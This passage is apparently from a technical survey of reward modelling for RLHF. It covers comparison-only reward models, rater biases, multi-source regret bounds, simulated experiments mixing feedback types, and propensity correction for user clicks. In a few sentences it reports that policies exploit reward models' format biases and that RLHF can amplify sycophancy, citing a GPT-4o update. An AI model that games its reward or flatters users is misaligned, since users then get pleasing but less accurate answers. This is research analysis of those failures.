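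Demonstrations also have limits. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a system that learns from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act.

When comparisons miss rare harms, the choice of prompts is at least as much the cause as the type of feedback. Suppose a dangerous request turns up once in 50,000 conversations. If a team draws 33,000 prompts at random from real traffic, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT's comparisons, there is a 52% chance that none contains it. A program could check every conversation, but the team could also write a few hundred dangerous requests and collect ordinary comparisons on the answers.

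### How far comparisons alone can go

The best evidence against the first premise is a family of reward models that learned only from comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and kept 26 million. Their best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the right answer. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. An experimental version that also used discarded pairs, with the labels flipped, reached 88.6.

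Comparisons are supposed to be weak feedback on correctness. In the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the wrong answer has the better style. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the experimental Skywork model did so 93.5% of the time.

The scores also translated into gains in training. On four chat benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33.2 after imitating example answers and 40.9 after reinforcement learning with the standard Skywork reward model. Meta's own finished version averaged 40.2. A Qwen model rose from 40.0 to 52.3, compared with 51.2 for its official version.

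The experimental model scored only about 68% on judging whether an answer followed precise instructions. On JudgeBench, a test of hard correctness questions, it scored 83.4, while a panel of language models scored 87.8. All seven benchmarks also use fixed prompts and answers, so none could measure whether advice was still useful a week later.

Quantity alone doesn't explain the results. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without quality control gave no improvement over the small starting set. Scores improved when people carefully labelled a small set of pairs and language models labelled many more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This process was repeated in rounds, each concentrating on pairs like those the reward model had just got wrong. After eight rounds, the human-guided data gave a score of 83, while filtering by models without human guidance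 levelled off at 74 to 75.

One experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotations (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, including to run code | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked on different pairs in each condition, and the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation. The gain of 0.4 in the second row could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 in the last row is hard to explain that way. The annotators gave the same type of label in every condition, but what they could find out before labeling differed.

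So Skywork-Reward-V2 is strong evidence that a reward model can do well when trained on one *type* of feedback. But its comparisons drew on people, language models, web searches and the results of running code, so it isn't evidence that one source of information is enough.

### Several types or several sources

Teams can turn almost any judgment into a comparison. Metz and colleagues suggest treating a correction as a win for the corrected version over the original. An answer with four stars beats one with two, and a reply that passes a check beats one that fails. Every column of the refund table would yield pairs, such as A over C from the customer and C over A from the policy check. A single Bradley–Terry model could be trained on all of them. The company would still need the account database, because nothing else contains the purchase date. On this view, practical systems need feedback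 from several sources, and using several types of feedback is just a convenience.

That is mostly right, but conversion loses information. As the example with H1 and H2 showed, comparisons don't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. If all three refund replies failed the policy check, there would be no pair to record, so the comparison data would omit a failure the company would badly want to know about.

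The source of feedback often determines its type as well. A customer may click thumbs up or down but won't rank three replies. Metz and colleagues list several factors besides type that may affect the quality of feedback, including the person's knowledge and the effort involved. They warn that feedback requiring a lot of effort may be incomplete or inaccurate. A team that insists on one type will lose some sources and get worse judgments from others.

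In an example budget, Liu and colleagues at Skywork assume that a pair costs $0.50 if a person checks it and $0.05 if language models label it. At those prices, $25,000 buys 50,000 human-checked pairs or 500,000 model-labelled ones. The cheaper pairs may not be better value, though. In the team's tests, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

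The cost of another kind of feedback depends heavily on the requirement being checked. Checking a refund costs almost nothing, since the company already stores purchase dates. The company would have to pay a lawyer to check whether legal advice is sound. Lasting usefulness is probably the hardest to observe, however much the company spends, because it depends on what happens after the conversation, and most users never report back.

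### Errors that people share

Different sources of feedback can share errors, as the ten raters did when the same confident tone misled them all. If annotators and users each prefer the wrong reply 20% of the time, both are wrong together 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when all the errors come from a shared taste.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and a range of open preference models all have strong biases towards particular formats, so replacing people with a language model won't remove this bias. When the researchers made less than 1% of an otherwise unbiased dataset favour certain formats, a reward model trained on it still picked up a substantial bias, which policies then exploited.

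*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the length of an answer also sways human judgments. In one set of crowdsourced comparisons, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces such biases to the training data of widely used reward models, where the features behind them are unevenly spread between the answers people chose and those they rejected.

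Not all of this is error, because people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Users may reward flattery more than annotators do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since people like to hear that they are right. If this is true, annotators and users both favor flattery, but users favor it more. Adding annotators' judgments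 to users' reactions would then reduce the reward for flattery, while adding users' reactions to annotators' judgments would increase it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of the sycophancy that can result.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions may also give raters correlated biases, which the usual checks for agreement won't remove.

A program that looks up a purchase date does not favor long or flattering replies. It can make other errors, for instance when the database is out of date, but these have little to do with an annotator's errors. The third premise is therefore strongest when the new source gets its information differently from the old one, and weakest when the new source is another group of people reading the same text or a language model trained on such people's choices.

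### What combining imperfect sources requires

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much random errors and lasting biases each worsen performance when a team combines several sources. In each of K rounds, a policy acts and M sources compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the policy's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but each source's differences, added up over all rounds, must stay below a cap, ω.

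*Regret* measures the cost of not having used the best policy from the start. In each round, it is the best policy's chance of beating the reference, according to the ideal judge, minus the chance of the policy actually used. Leaving aside constants, logarithmic factors and the cost of learning how the environment works, the total over all rounds is at most about

√(K / M) + ω

Shi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can get below the larger of these two terms.

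With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω at 20, the bound is 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 sources it drops to 10 + 20 = 30, but adding more sources never reduces the 20. If the team instead adds to the original four a fifth source whose differences add up to 500, the bound rises to about 45 + 500 = 545, nearly eight times the original, because the cap ω has to cover the worst source. The method gives less weight to rounds in which its estimates are uncertain, but it doesn't identify the bad source. A team that knows which source is bad would get a better guarantee by dropping it.

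Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this method's regret grows like ω√K. With ω = 20 and K = 10,000 rounds, that is 2,000 instead of 70.

The guarantee comes with demanding conditions:

- **Independence.** Once the two pieces of behaviour are given, the sources' labels must be independent. Raters who are all tired at the end of the same shift would violate this.
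- **Shrinking bias.** For the policy's average shortfall to approach zero, each source's average difference from the ideal judge has to approach zero too. A source that is off by 5 percentage points in every round has a total of 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000. A steady fondness for long answers is just this sort of error, and in the worst case no method can overcome it.
- **A known cap.** The team has to choose an upper limit for ω beforehand, and the guarantee lapses if the limit is too low.
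- **One format and one aim.** All the sources give comparisons, and a single ideal judge defines what is right. The bounds don't cover a mixture of thumbs, ratings and test results, or people who want different things.

The billing assistant breaks the last condition in both ways. Its feedback comes in three formats, and the customer wants the money and isn't a noisy judge of the company's refund policy. Suppose the company gives a thumbs-up or a pass 1 point, a thumbs-down or a fail 0, and the annotator's three ranks 1, 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, C gets 2 points, A gets 1.5 and B gets 1. If the customer's reaction counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the others, A wins and the assistant pays out. The company can prevent that by rejecting any reply that fails the policy check, whatever its other scores.

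That makes the fourth premise believable for systems in which someone knows which source to trust on which question, but the bounds don't support it when a team pools all its feedback in one dataset and hopes the errors cancel.

### When one type is enough

A single type of feedback can be enough if all of these hold:

- The person or program giving it can see what matters at the time, or can look it up.
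- The prompts include the rare cases that would do serious harm.
- The system only has to choose between answers to the same prompt, or the feedback also shows whether an answer is good enough to send.
- All improvements matter about equally, or the labels record how much each one matters.
- A separate check on a sample of answers finds no strong bias that the judges share.

The separate check is itself a second kind of feedback, but the team needs it only for testing, and a small amount is enough.

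A tool that suggests headlines to an editor could meet all five conditions with comparisons alone, because the editor can see everything that matters and rejects bad suggestions. A system that only needs to give correct final answers to maths problems could train only on a program's check of those answers.

The billing assistant fails the first condition because its annotators can't see the account. If the company showed them the purchase date, much as Skywork gave its annotators a search engine, comparisons might be enough to teach the assistant when to refuse a refund. But the comparisons still wouldn't show which customers had to write in again.

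## Controlled experiments with several feedback types

Simulated robot tasks let researchers measure how much a second kind of feedback helps, because these tasks have a formula for scoring behavior. The billing example doesn't allow this, since nobody has a formula for a good reply. Researchers can hide the robot task's formula from the learner, use it to generate artificial ratings or comparisons, and train a reward model on them. They then use the reward model to train a policy and score that policy with the hidden formula. Because a program generates the feedback, they can repeat the experiment with any mixture of feedback types.

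Two papers with three authors in common ran controlled experiments with several feedback types. In both, all the feedback derives from one hidden reward, so neither can test the stronger argument from the refund example, which was for adding a source with information that the others lack.

### Six types in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. Six of the environments are simulated locomotion tasks, such as HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d, one is a robot-arm task, and three are driving tasks. The researchers first trained expert policies on the true reward and saved copies during training. They then recorded clips of up to 50 steps from these copies to cover different levels of skill.

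| Type | What the program supplied | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10, based on the clip's total reward | To predict the grade |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more, leaving out near-ties | To score the winner higher |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert | To score the expert above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's clip from the same starting point as a worse one | To score the expert above the original |
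| Description | The average reward of a group of similar moments | To predict the average |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups earns more | To score the better group higher |

Each dataset contained 10,000 clips or, for the two descriptive feedback types, 10,000 groups of moments. The researchers generated five datasets to account for random variation among them.

With error-free feedback, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive types usually did best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In three environments, some types produced policies as good as the experts, but in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

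The success of descriptions in these experiments may overstate how well they would work with human feedback, because a program calculates the true average reward of each group and provides it as a number. In HalfCheetah, a group is a set of similar body positions, speeds and motor commands. A person who could accurately score 10,000 of these groups would have little need for RLHF. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

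The researchers then added errors to the feedback, on a scale meant to be comparable across types. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the error added to a rating had a standard deviation of about 1 point out of 10. Errors in comparisons occurred mostly between clips with similar rewards, as they probably would with people. For demonstrations, the researchers added random noise to the expert's recorded positions and movements.

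As the noise grew in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from descriptions lost less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from fitting tiny differences between nearly equal clips. The ranking of feedback types by robustness depends on how the noise is scaled for each type, and nobody has shown that a one-point error in a rating is as common among real people as a given amount of noise in a demonstration.

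### Reward accuracy and policy performance

Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a reward model tracks the true reward and how well the policy trained on it performs. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward on held-out clips, but the policies trained on them performed poorly. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower, but the policies came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations.

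The demonstration result is consistent with the training data. The reward model learned to score expert clips above random movement, so its score measures roughly how expert-like a movement is. That score can be a bad estimate of the points earned at each step and still improve a policy. The poor policies in Ant may have the same cause that Liu and colleagues described for language models, since training moves a policy away from the behaviour in the held-out clips.

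Baur and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with MAVRL, their method for learning from four types together. They score policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. They also measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, ignoring differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a constant added to every reward. In a small grid world with a cliff, an early version of the paper reports these results for two pairs of types:

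| Feedback | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and ratings | 0.466 | 49.5 |
| Demonstrations and stops | 0.606 | 72.2 |

The pair of feedback types with the less accurate reward model produced a much better policy. A team could choose badly if it picks feedback types by how well the reward model predicts held-out judgments. To find out which types work best, it has to train policies, and that usually takes much more compute than testing the reward model.

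### Averaging separate reward models

Metz and colleagues tried the simplest way to combine the six types, which is to train a reward model on each and average the scores. In a second version, they gave less weight to a model's score where the model was uncertain.

In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average one. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type. Matching the best type is useful if nobody knows beforehand which type that will be. But each of the six models had its own 10,000 items, so the combination used six times as many items as any single model, though many were about the same clips. If each type had supplied information the others lacked, one might hope the combination would beat the best single type. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

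Averaging reward models' estimates can waste information even when each model's uncertainty is accurate. In an invented grid world, a supervisor always stops the robot near a cliff edge. A model trained on these stops estimates the reward at the edge as −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model trained on demonstrations has no data from the edge because no expert went there, so its estimate stays at the starting guess of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The plain average is −1.5, and weighting each model by 1 divided by its standard deviation gives −2. Both averages make the edge look safer than the evidence suggests because they treat the second model's starting guess as evidence that the reward is 0.

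Multiplying likelihoods avoids this. The demonstrations contain no information about the edge, so their likelihood is about the same for any reward there, and the estimate stays near −3. Averaging also requires all the models' scores to be on comparable scales.

### How MAVRL learns one reward from four types

MAVRL puts the product of likelihoods into practice for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. The exact calculation would have to consider every possible reward function, which is out of the question for anything but tiny problems. Baur and colleagues approximate it by training two neural networks together:

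1. The program takes a batch of feedback of each type and looks up the steps of behaviour that the feedback refers to.
2. The first network, the *reward encoder*, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each step. All four types share this network.
3. The program draws one possible reward for each step from that range.
4. The second network estimates the Q values that the formulas for demonstrations and stops need.
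5. Each type's own likelihood formula gives the probability of the feedback in the batch, given these rewards and Q values.
6. The program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracts two penalties. One keeps the rewards near a starting assumption of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other keeps the two networks consistent.
7. The program adjusts both networks to raise the result, and the cycle starts again.

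The consistency penalty lets demonstrations and ratings shape the same reward estimate. Suppose the second network's Q-value is 9 for the current step and 7 for the next, with a discount factor of 0.9. The current step's reward should then be 9 − 0.9 × 7 = 2.7. If the encoder's mean for that step is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 2.7 is 3.4 standard deviations away from it, and the penalty pushes both networks to change.

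When the batch contains a comparison between two clips, the program sums the sampled rewards in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula. For a demonstration, it calculates the probability of the expert's steps given Q. The main difference from the method Metz and colleagues used is that the program doesn't convert one type of feedback into the other, whereas they converted demonstrations into comparisons in which the demonstration was preferred to random behaviour.

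Nobody has to set the weight of each feedback type by hand, as Baur and colleagues stress, but somebody still has to choose the noise settings those weights depend on. The researchers also tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each combination of feedback types in each environment. Their released code lists 66 tuning studies for the main table, one for each of 11 combinations in six environments. In a simulation, the hidden reward can guide such tuning, but a company has no equivalent to guide its own.

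### Where combining helped and where it hurt

The six environments are three grid worlds, the balancing task CartPole, the swinging task Acrobot, and LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft. The 11 combinations are each of the four feedback types alone, the six pairs, and all four together.

In the published version, all four feedback types together scored 100, 100 and 95.3 in the three grid worlds. In the early version's CartPole results, comparisons alone scored 64.7 and ratings alone 69.8, but the two together scored 97.7. Demonstrations and stops together scored only 12.2, well below ratings alone, and most combinations with stops did poorly in CartPole.

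LunarLander is the clearest failure. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and all four types together scored 93.5. (A score above 100 is possible because the policy trained on the true reward is only approximately the best.) The early version, whose figures for the two were 115.6 and 80.4, shows what happened with the other types:

| Feedback in LunarLander | Alone | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
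| Comparisons | −3.8 | 30.0 |
| Ratings | 3.6 | 38.3 |
| Stops | −22.2 | 55.7 |

Policies trained with only one of the other three types performed about as well as random behaviour, or worse. Adding any one of these types to the demonstrations cut the score by more than half. Baur and colleagues suggest that rewards in LunarLander are sparse and that judgments of short clips can mislead. The simulated annotators judged 32-step clips, and one from mid-flight probably reveals little about whether the craft will land safely.

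So a team that already has excellent demonstrations could make its system worse by adding weak feedback of other types, at least with this method. Baur and colleagues' plain-language summary therefore overstates the result in saying that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone".

Combining feedback types looked better when conditions changed. The researchers froze the learned rewards, altered the environments, and trained new policies on those rewards. For example, they made some actions random, changed the lengths of Acrobot's two links, or added gravity and wind to LunarLander. Policies based on all four types generally lost less performance than policies based on one, and policies that simply imitated the expert did poorly in the altered LunarLander. This fits the theory of Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward that a robot learns correctly from demonstrations in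 one environment can become wrong when the probabilities of its actions' outcomes change.

### Complementary information or more data

In the main results, a model trained on a combination of feedback types gets the full amount of each type. For the grid worlds in the early version, the full amounts were 64 comparisons, 1 demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The model trained only on comparisons had 64 pieces of feedback, while the model trained on all four types had 385. A higher score for a combination could therefore come from complementary information or simply from more data.

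The published version has a dedicated equal-budget table. The early version instead varied the amount of each type separately, which makes it possible to see what an extra piece of feedback is worth. These are its scores for ratings and comparisons in two of the grid worlds:

| Feedback | Total pieces | Grid with a cliff | Grid with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 comparisons | 128 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
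| 64 ratings and 64 comparisons | 128 | 49.5 | 20.0 |
| 128 ratings | 128 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 128 ratings and 128 comparisons | 256 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With the total fixed at 128, the mixture did better than comparisons alone but worse than ratings alone in both grids, so replacing half of the ratings with another type of feedback hurt performance.

Part of the reason is that each rating carries more information than a comparison. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most 1 bit, while a rating on the simulation's five-grade scale, where the grades are about equally common, conveys up to 2.3 bits. The totals are therefore at most 128 bits for the comparisons, 213 for the mixture and 297 for the ratings, which is the same order as the scores. The simulated ratings also contained no errors, whereas the simulated comparisons included random ones. Real annotators are often less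 consistent with ratings, so this table doesn't show that ratings are the better choice in practice.

The last row scores lower than the row above it in both grids, even though it includes all the same ratings plus 128 comparisons. Correctly weighted evidence shouldn't make an estimate worse on average, so the loss must come from the approximation, the training, a mismatch between the formulas and the simulated feedback, or luck.

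Differences of 20 points between two mixtures may well be due to luck, even though each score averages ten runs. Adding a second demonstration lowered the score from 62.6 to 32.0 in the cliff grid and from 65.0 to 45.5 in the sparse grid.

Demonstrations and stops are better evidence of complementary information. In the cliff grid, 256 stops gave a score of 37.4, one demonstration gave 62.6, and the two together gave 72.2. In the sparse grid, the scores were 35.0, 65.0 and 75.0. Findings by Baur and colleagues suggest why the combination helps. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's route but left it uncertain elsewhere, while stops mostly marked bad regions without showing where to go. The gain over the demonstration alone is about 10 points in each grid, which is modest given how much the scores vary.

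Comparing feedback types by the number of pieces isn't fair, because some take longer to give. On these figures, one demonstration was worth more than 64 ratings (41.3 in the cliff grid and 35.0 in the sparse one) and less than 128. A team that had to choose between them would do better with the demonstration if it took no longer to give than 64 ratings, and better with ratings if it took longer than 128. A practical argument needs this kind of exchange rate, which would have to come from timing real people on the real task rather than from averages over benchmarks.

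### When the demonstrations are worse than assumed

Metz and colleagues' first argument for using several feedback types was that one type could correct biases in another. In Baur and colleagues' test with wrong noise settings, described earlier, MAVRL coped well unless the settings were wrong for demonstrations. That error cut its score by half or more in two grid worlds, and from 95.3 to 73.0 in a third. The other three types were still sound in all of these tests, but they didn't prevent the drops.

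The simulated demonstrators in the grid worlds normally had a β of 10, and Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high gives every mistake too much weight. The early version also used only one demonstration in the grid worlds, so there were no good ones to offset a bad one, whereas one wrong comparison among 64 does limited harm. Real demonstrations are often few and awkward to give, so this result is a reason to check them first, for example with a calibration phase like the one in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments.

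### Experiments in robotics

Robotics researchers had been combining demonstrations and comparisons for years before these benchmarks, often in separate phases. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) starts with demonstrations, which narrow down the possible rewards. The robot then uses the demonstrations to pick useful pairs of movements, and asks the person to choose one from each pair. Bıyık and colleagues developed this approach further in a 2022 paper.

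It makes sense to collect demonstrations before comparisons because a demonstration can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards. An ideal comparison splits the remaining candidates in half, so the robot needs about ten answers to find the right one. If a demonstration first rules out all but 30, the robot needs only about five. The demonstration is worth giving if it takes less effort than the five comparisons it replaces. It can be imperfect, as long as it doesn't rule out the true reward.

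In numerical experiments, Palan and colleagues' method needed substantially less data than a standard method that actively chose its comparisons but had no demonstrations. This is evidence that rough demonstrations and precise comparisons provide complementary information, but it doesn't show that combining them is a better use of a person's time.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey dropped the fixed phases and let a person teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task, pushing it as it moves or choosing between movements, in any mixture. They assume that each input is a deliberate improvement. If someone pushes the arm lower while it carries a cup, the program generates slightly distorted versions of the corrected movement and trains the reward model to score the corrected movement above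 them. The robot then looks for the movement with the highest learned reward.

This method needs no list of relevant features, such as the cup's height or its distance from the table, which many earlier robot methods required. But the number of distorted versions affects how much each type of feedback counts. If the program makes 20 for a demonstration and one for a choice, the demonstration supplies 20 training pairs. Because all 20 come from a single human act, a mistake in that act makes them all wrong. Baur and colleagues make the related criticism that design choices such as sampling rates fix the relative influence of each type.

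People's skill with the interface matters at least as much as the method. With less slippery controls, demonstrations from the seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study might have been the more useful type of feedback. A benchmark that uses the same number of pieces of feedback and a standard amount of noise for every type can't measure the effect of this skill.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and Metz and colleagues call extending the work to language models a crucial next step. Baur and colleagues note that the method behind MAVRL, which handles one type of feedback, has already been used to train reward models for language. That makes the extension plausible. But a chat assistant has no hidden reward formula to score the result, so researchers would need to judge the finished policy in some independent way.

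### What simulated feedback leaves out

The simulations favor the methods in several ways. MAVRL's likelihood formulas mostly have the same form as the rules that generate the feedback, so except in the corruption tests, the method starts with a nearly correct model of its annotators. The program also draws random errors separately for each feedback type, so these experiments contain almost none of the shared errors that make combining human feedback risky.

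The simulated annotators also have access to the exact reward of everything in a clip. If a robot starts a clip lying face down and gets up as well as any robot could, the program in Metz and colleagues' experiments gives it a low rating, because it spent most of the clip on the floor and so its total reward is low. A person might well be impressed. The researchers also tried rating each clip by how far it fell short of what an expert could have achieved from the same starting point, which is closer to how people seem to judge, but they used the total reward for their main results.

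The simulated annotators don't get tired, decide whether a clip is worth reacting to, or want different things from one another. The datasets are also fixed, so the program never labels the new behaviour that a policy discovers while it exploits the reward model. Because the learned reward is only well defined near behaviour in the data, Metz and colleagues don't expect their policies to surpass the experts easily.

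Baur and colleagues' third argument for using several types of feedback was that a system could choose what to ask for next. Fixed datasets can't test this either, and they leave it for future work. MAVRL estimates how uncertain each part of the reward is, so it could perhaps request a demonstration where it has none, or a comparison where two routes look equally good. Using several types may help most in this setting, because a system that can choose doesn't have to collect the feedback that turned out to add nothing.

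## Users' reactions and behaviour as feedback

Unlike the simulated annotators in these experiments, who judged every clip the program showed them, a product's users choose whether to judge an answer and usually don't. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give ratings such as a thumbs-up. Developers still want users' judgments because they cost almost nothing to collect and users know what they wanted, while annotators have to guess.

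### Reactions, behaviour and replies

A *user signal* is any reaction or action by a product's user that a developer uses as feedback. Users give explicit reactions, such as a thumb or a heart, to pass judgment. Meta has trained a reward model on one of these, its Love reaction. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour, such as copying an answer, that a developer reads as a judgment although the user didn't mean it as one. Feedback in conversation falls between the two, because someone who types "no, I meant the other file" is criticising the answer on purpose, but only to get a better one.

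Researchers define implicit feedback differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, apply the term to such replies, while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply it to copies, shares and even likes.

Some signals are hard to read whatever one calls them:

- **A copied answer** is implicit feedback and usually favourable. But a programmer may copy code to test it and then throw it away, and a teacher may copy a bad answer to show a class.
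- **A regenerated answer** usually means that the user wasn't happy with the first version. Someone looking for a name for a café may just want more names. If the user then copies the new version, the developer has something close to a comparison between two answers to the same prompt.
- **Silence** isn't feedback at all until somebody decides what it means. The user may have got what they needed, given up, or gone to lunch.

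### Why silence isn't a negative label

Suppose 10,000 people see answer A, a plain, correct explanation, and another 10,000 see answer B, which is less useful but funny. People who like B are more inclined to click.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 6,000 (60%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 2% | 5% |
| Thumbs-up recorded | 120 | 200 |
| Recorded rate | 1.2% | 2.0% |
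| Satisfied users who stay silent | 5,880 | 3,800 |

A reward model trained on the recorded rates would prefer B. The rates mislead because each is a product of two numbers:

recorded rate = share of users who are satisfied × propensity

The *propensity* is the probability that a user who holds a judgment expresses it in a way the system records. Dividing each thumbs-up rate by the propensity restores the right order, with 1.2% / 0.02 = 60% of users satisfied with A and 2.0% / 0.05 = 40% with B. In effect, each thumbs-up represents 50 satisfied users for A and 20 for B.

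The data also contain no reliable negatives, as the last row of the table shows. A team that labels every silent user as dissatisfied will be wrong about 5,880 of A's 9,880 silent users. Silence is very weak evidence here, because learning that a user didn't click lowers the chance that they liked A only from 60% to 59.5%. If 90% of satisfied users clicked, silence would be much stronger evidence, because only 600 of the 4,600 silent users, or 13%, would be satisfied.

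Collecting thumbs-down as well doesn't solve this, because dissatisfied users click at a different rate from satisfied ones. If 6% of A's 4,000 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the log contains 120 thumbs up and 240 down. Approval then appears to be 33%, although the answer satisfies 60% of users.

The correction is easy once the propensities are known, but the log doesn't contain them. A recorded rate of 1.2% could come from 60% satisfaction with a propensity of 2%, or from 24% satisfaction with a propensity of 5%. If the team puts A's propensity at 3% when it is really 2%, A's corrected satisfaction drops from 60% to 40%, which ties it with B. A team could ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped and compare their replies with their clicks. Some people will ignore the survey too, so this only reduces the problem.

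### Estimating satisfaction and propensity together

ImplicitRM, a method from Wang and colleagues, tries to handle missing negatives and unequal propensities together. Most earlier methods handled only one of these problems. Those that corrected for propensity needed definite negative labels, and those that didn't need negatives usually assumed that every response without feedback was equally likely to have satisfied the user.

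ImplicitRM assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in a situation where they would copy a good answer. That gives four groups of cases. Copied answers all belong to the group "liked and would copy", and uncopied ones could belong to any of the other three. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and two small networks read it. One estimates the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates the propensity.
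2. The program assigns a copied answer to "liked and would copy".
3. It divides an uncopied answer among the other three groups according to the current estimates.
4. It trains both networks towards these divided labels and starts again.

Take two uncopied answers, one from a casual chat and one to a factual question. The first network gives each a 60% chance that the user liked it, but the second estimates a propensity of 2% for the chat and 90% for the factual question. The division comes out like this:

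| Group | Casual chat | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, but wouldn't copy anything here | 59.5% | 13.0% |
| Disliked it, would have copied a good answer | 0.8% | 78.3% |
| Disliked it, and wouldn't copy anything here | 39.7% | 8.7% |

If the user doesn't copy the response, the estimate barely changes for the casual chat but falls from 60% towards 13% for the factual question.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the divided labels match the true probabilities, the training loss equals, on average, the loss from knowing every user's real opinion. This condition may well not hold, because the program computes the labels from the same estimates that it is training. Under the method's assumptions, the log also depends only on the product of satisfaction and propensity. If the two networks swapped outputs, so that the first output 2% and the second 60%, they would fit the copies equally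 well. Training therefore needs something besides the copies to determine which number is satisfaction and which is propensity.

The experiments used three public datasets with ratings, which the researchers reduced to "liked" and "disliked" before hiding some of the labels. They scored each reward model by R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

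| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Counting silence as dislike did badly. On each dataset, the best rival method achieved more than four-fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement over that baseline. The researchers also trained policies with the safety reward models. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.8% for safe responses with the reward model that counted silence as dislike, 90.6% with the best rival and 92.6% with ImplicitRM.

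The users who copied answers in these experiments were simulated. According to the paper's appendix, they always acted on answers they liked and on half of those they disliked, and the program then hid liked answers at random until the chosen share remained. On that description, every liked answer had the same chance of a recorded copy. The results are therefore decent evidence that the method can handle missing negatives, but they hardly test its correction for propensities that differ between answers, which was supposed to be its advantage.

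The method also treats every copy as approval, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation because people misclick. The bigger problem is probably that the safety experiments equated "liked" with harmless, while a real user who asks for something harmful likes the answer that provides it.

### What people say when an answer disappoints them

Replies give richer feedback than clicks, and such feedback is fairly common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% tried again with some feedback on the last answer, and 4.8% just repeated the prompt. Praise made up 1.25%, so messages with a correction or clarification were about 21 times as common as messages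 with praise.

The counts depend on what qualifies as feedback. "Now add a chart", for example, could be a complaint that the chart is missing or just the next task. GPT-4o classified about 45% of follow-up messages as feedback of some kind, including messages that only repeated an earlier request. Liu and colleagues also read a small sample of conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 messages that came second in WildChat conversations.

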